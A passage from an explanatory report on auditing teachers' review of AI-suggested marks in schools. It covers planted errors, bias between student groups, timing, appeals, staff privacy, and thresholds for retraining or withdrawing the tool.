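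Dong and colleagues found that raters seldom revised their scores even when they had noticed an error. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the raters had given their own scores before seeing the AI's, so rejecting a bad suggestion often meant leaving their score alone. A teacher who has only the AI's mark, however, has to change it to correct an error.

Planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. If the school plants a 20 on a ten-point exercise, nearly everyone will catch it, and the school will overestimate c. The school should keep errors that teachers find hard to catch but discard any where the right mark is disputable. Dong and colleagues excluded eight of their original 34 for similar reasons.

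A planted mark must never reach a student's record. The safest material is anonymous work by students who have left, stored where the software can't send marks to the gradebook, comments to students or data to the risk model. If the school uses current work, it should first decide the student's real mark, as exam boards do, and stop the planted suggestion and the teacher's response to it from reaching any of these. The school should check its student records after every test.

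A separate practice session is even safer, but teachers may behave differently in it. Holmes and colleagues found slightly more variation between examiners in their study than in live marking, and thought the lower stakes were probably one reason.

For risk scores, the school can show teachers anonymous records of former students, whose results it already knows. It can then check whether the teachers' overrides improved precision and recall.

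### Harsh errors, lenient errors and student groups

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If half the marks are two points too high and half are two points too low, the average difference is zero even though every mark is wrong. The school should calculate c separately for harsh and lenient errors, because the Greek experiment on teachers' corrections suggested that teachers may not correct both equally well.

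The AI's own marks can also be mostly too harsh or too lenient. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects marked out of 100. All seven models gave lower marks on average, from 6 points lower for Haiku 4.5 to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5.5's marks correlated best with the assistants' marks but were 41 points lower on average. The models used a slightly different rubric and had no report on how the code ran, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the models differed enough from one another that a school should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

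The school should also compare e, c and h between groups of students. The software could make the same number of errors for two groups, but teachers might correct more of them for one group. Because one group may have only a few errors, the school can combine several terms, or plant the same exercise under different invented names, much as Quinn did with American teachers.

### Time and appeals

The time a teacher spends on each exercise can show that her review was too quick. If a page takes four minutes to read and the log records ten seconds, she probably didn't read it, unless she had already read it on paper. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, because she may have been interrupted. Timing is most useful when combined with planted errors, because it can then show whether teachers miss more of them when they hurry.

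Appeals are the last test because they arrive late and reveal few errors, especially marks that are too high. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which describes a system for marking programming work, reports that none of 24 students asked for a regrade on four AI-assisted assessments. That is a small sample, and the paper calls the result anecdotal. A school should count the appeals it upheld and look for the cause of each.

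### Keeping the tests from becoming surveillance

These tests record how fast each teacher works, how often she disagrees with the software and which errors she misses. A head teacher could easily use this record to rank staff, although there is usually too little data for that. If a teacher catches two of five planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 77%.

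Ranking teachers would also distort the results. Teachers will change more correct marks if the school rewards overrides, and read less if it rewards speed. The school should tell teachers beforehand that it will plant errors, without saying where, and agree with them what it will record, who can see the records and when it will delete them. Reports should normally cover a department or question type, and teachers should see their own results. The school should not use the records in decisions about pay.

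Complete anonymity would go too far, because students have an interest in knowing that someone read their work. If one teacher repeatedly approves the suggested marks for a whole class in a minute, a manager should talk to her, starting with how much time the school gave her to review them.

### When to retrain, step down or withdraw

As with a risk model, the school should set its limits before it sees the results. Ofqual advises taking account of the subject and type of assessment when setting thresholds for marking consistency, so a single limit for algebra and essays would make little sense. A reasonable starting limit is the error rate of the same teachers marking the same kind of work unaided.

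| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Teachers miss one recognisable kind of error | Retrain them with examples, then test again with new planted errors |
| Teachers don't have time to read the work | Give them more time or fewer exercises, since training won't help |
| Reviewed marks are still less accurate than unaided marks after retraining | Lower the level of assistance, by hiding the AI's mark until the teacher has entered her own or by showing relevant passages without a mark |
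| Errors remain above the limit at the lower level, or fall clearly more on one group and the supplier can't correct this | Withdraw the tool for that type of work |
| A planted mark reaches a student's record | Stop the tests, correct the record and tell the student |

If the teacher's review makes the AI's marks worse, the school can drop the review and use the AI's marks alone for a practice quiz. When a mark counts, a person must decide and the law may require human oversight, so the school should keep the review and change how the teacher uses the tool.

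Withdrawal doesn't correct marks that students have already received. The school should re-mark earlier exercises that the same fault could have affected, starting with those that influenced a student's next step. Exam boards may similarly go back over papers marked by an examiner they have stopped.

For work that counts, a school should keep using suggested marks only if blind re-marking and planted errors show that its teachers' reviewed marks are at least as accurate as their unaided ones. The formula is arithmetic, so it needs no trial. Strong evidence shows that testing markers on work whose correct marks are already known is practical on a large scale, but it comes from examiners who see no AI suggestion. The evidence on how many planted errors teachers would catch is weak, because it comes from 12 people scoring videos. The rules for retraining and withdrawal are adapted from exam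 boards' practice, and nobody has tested them in schools.
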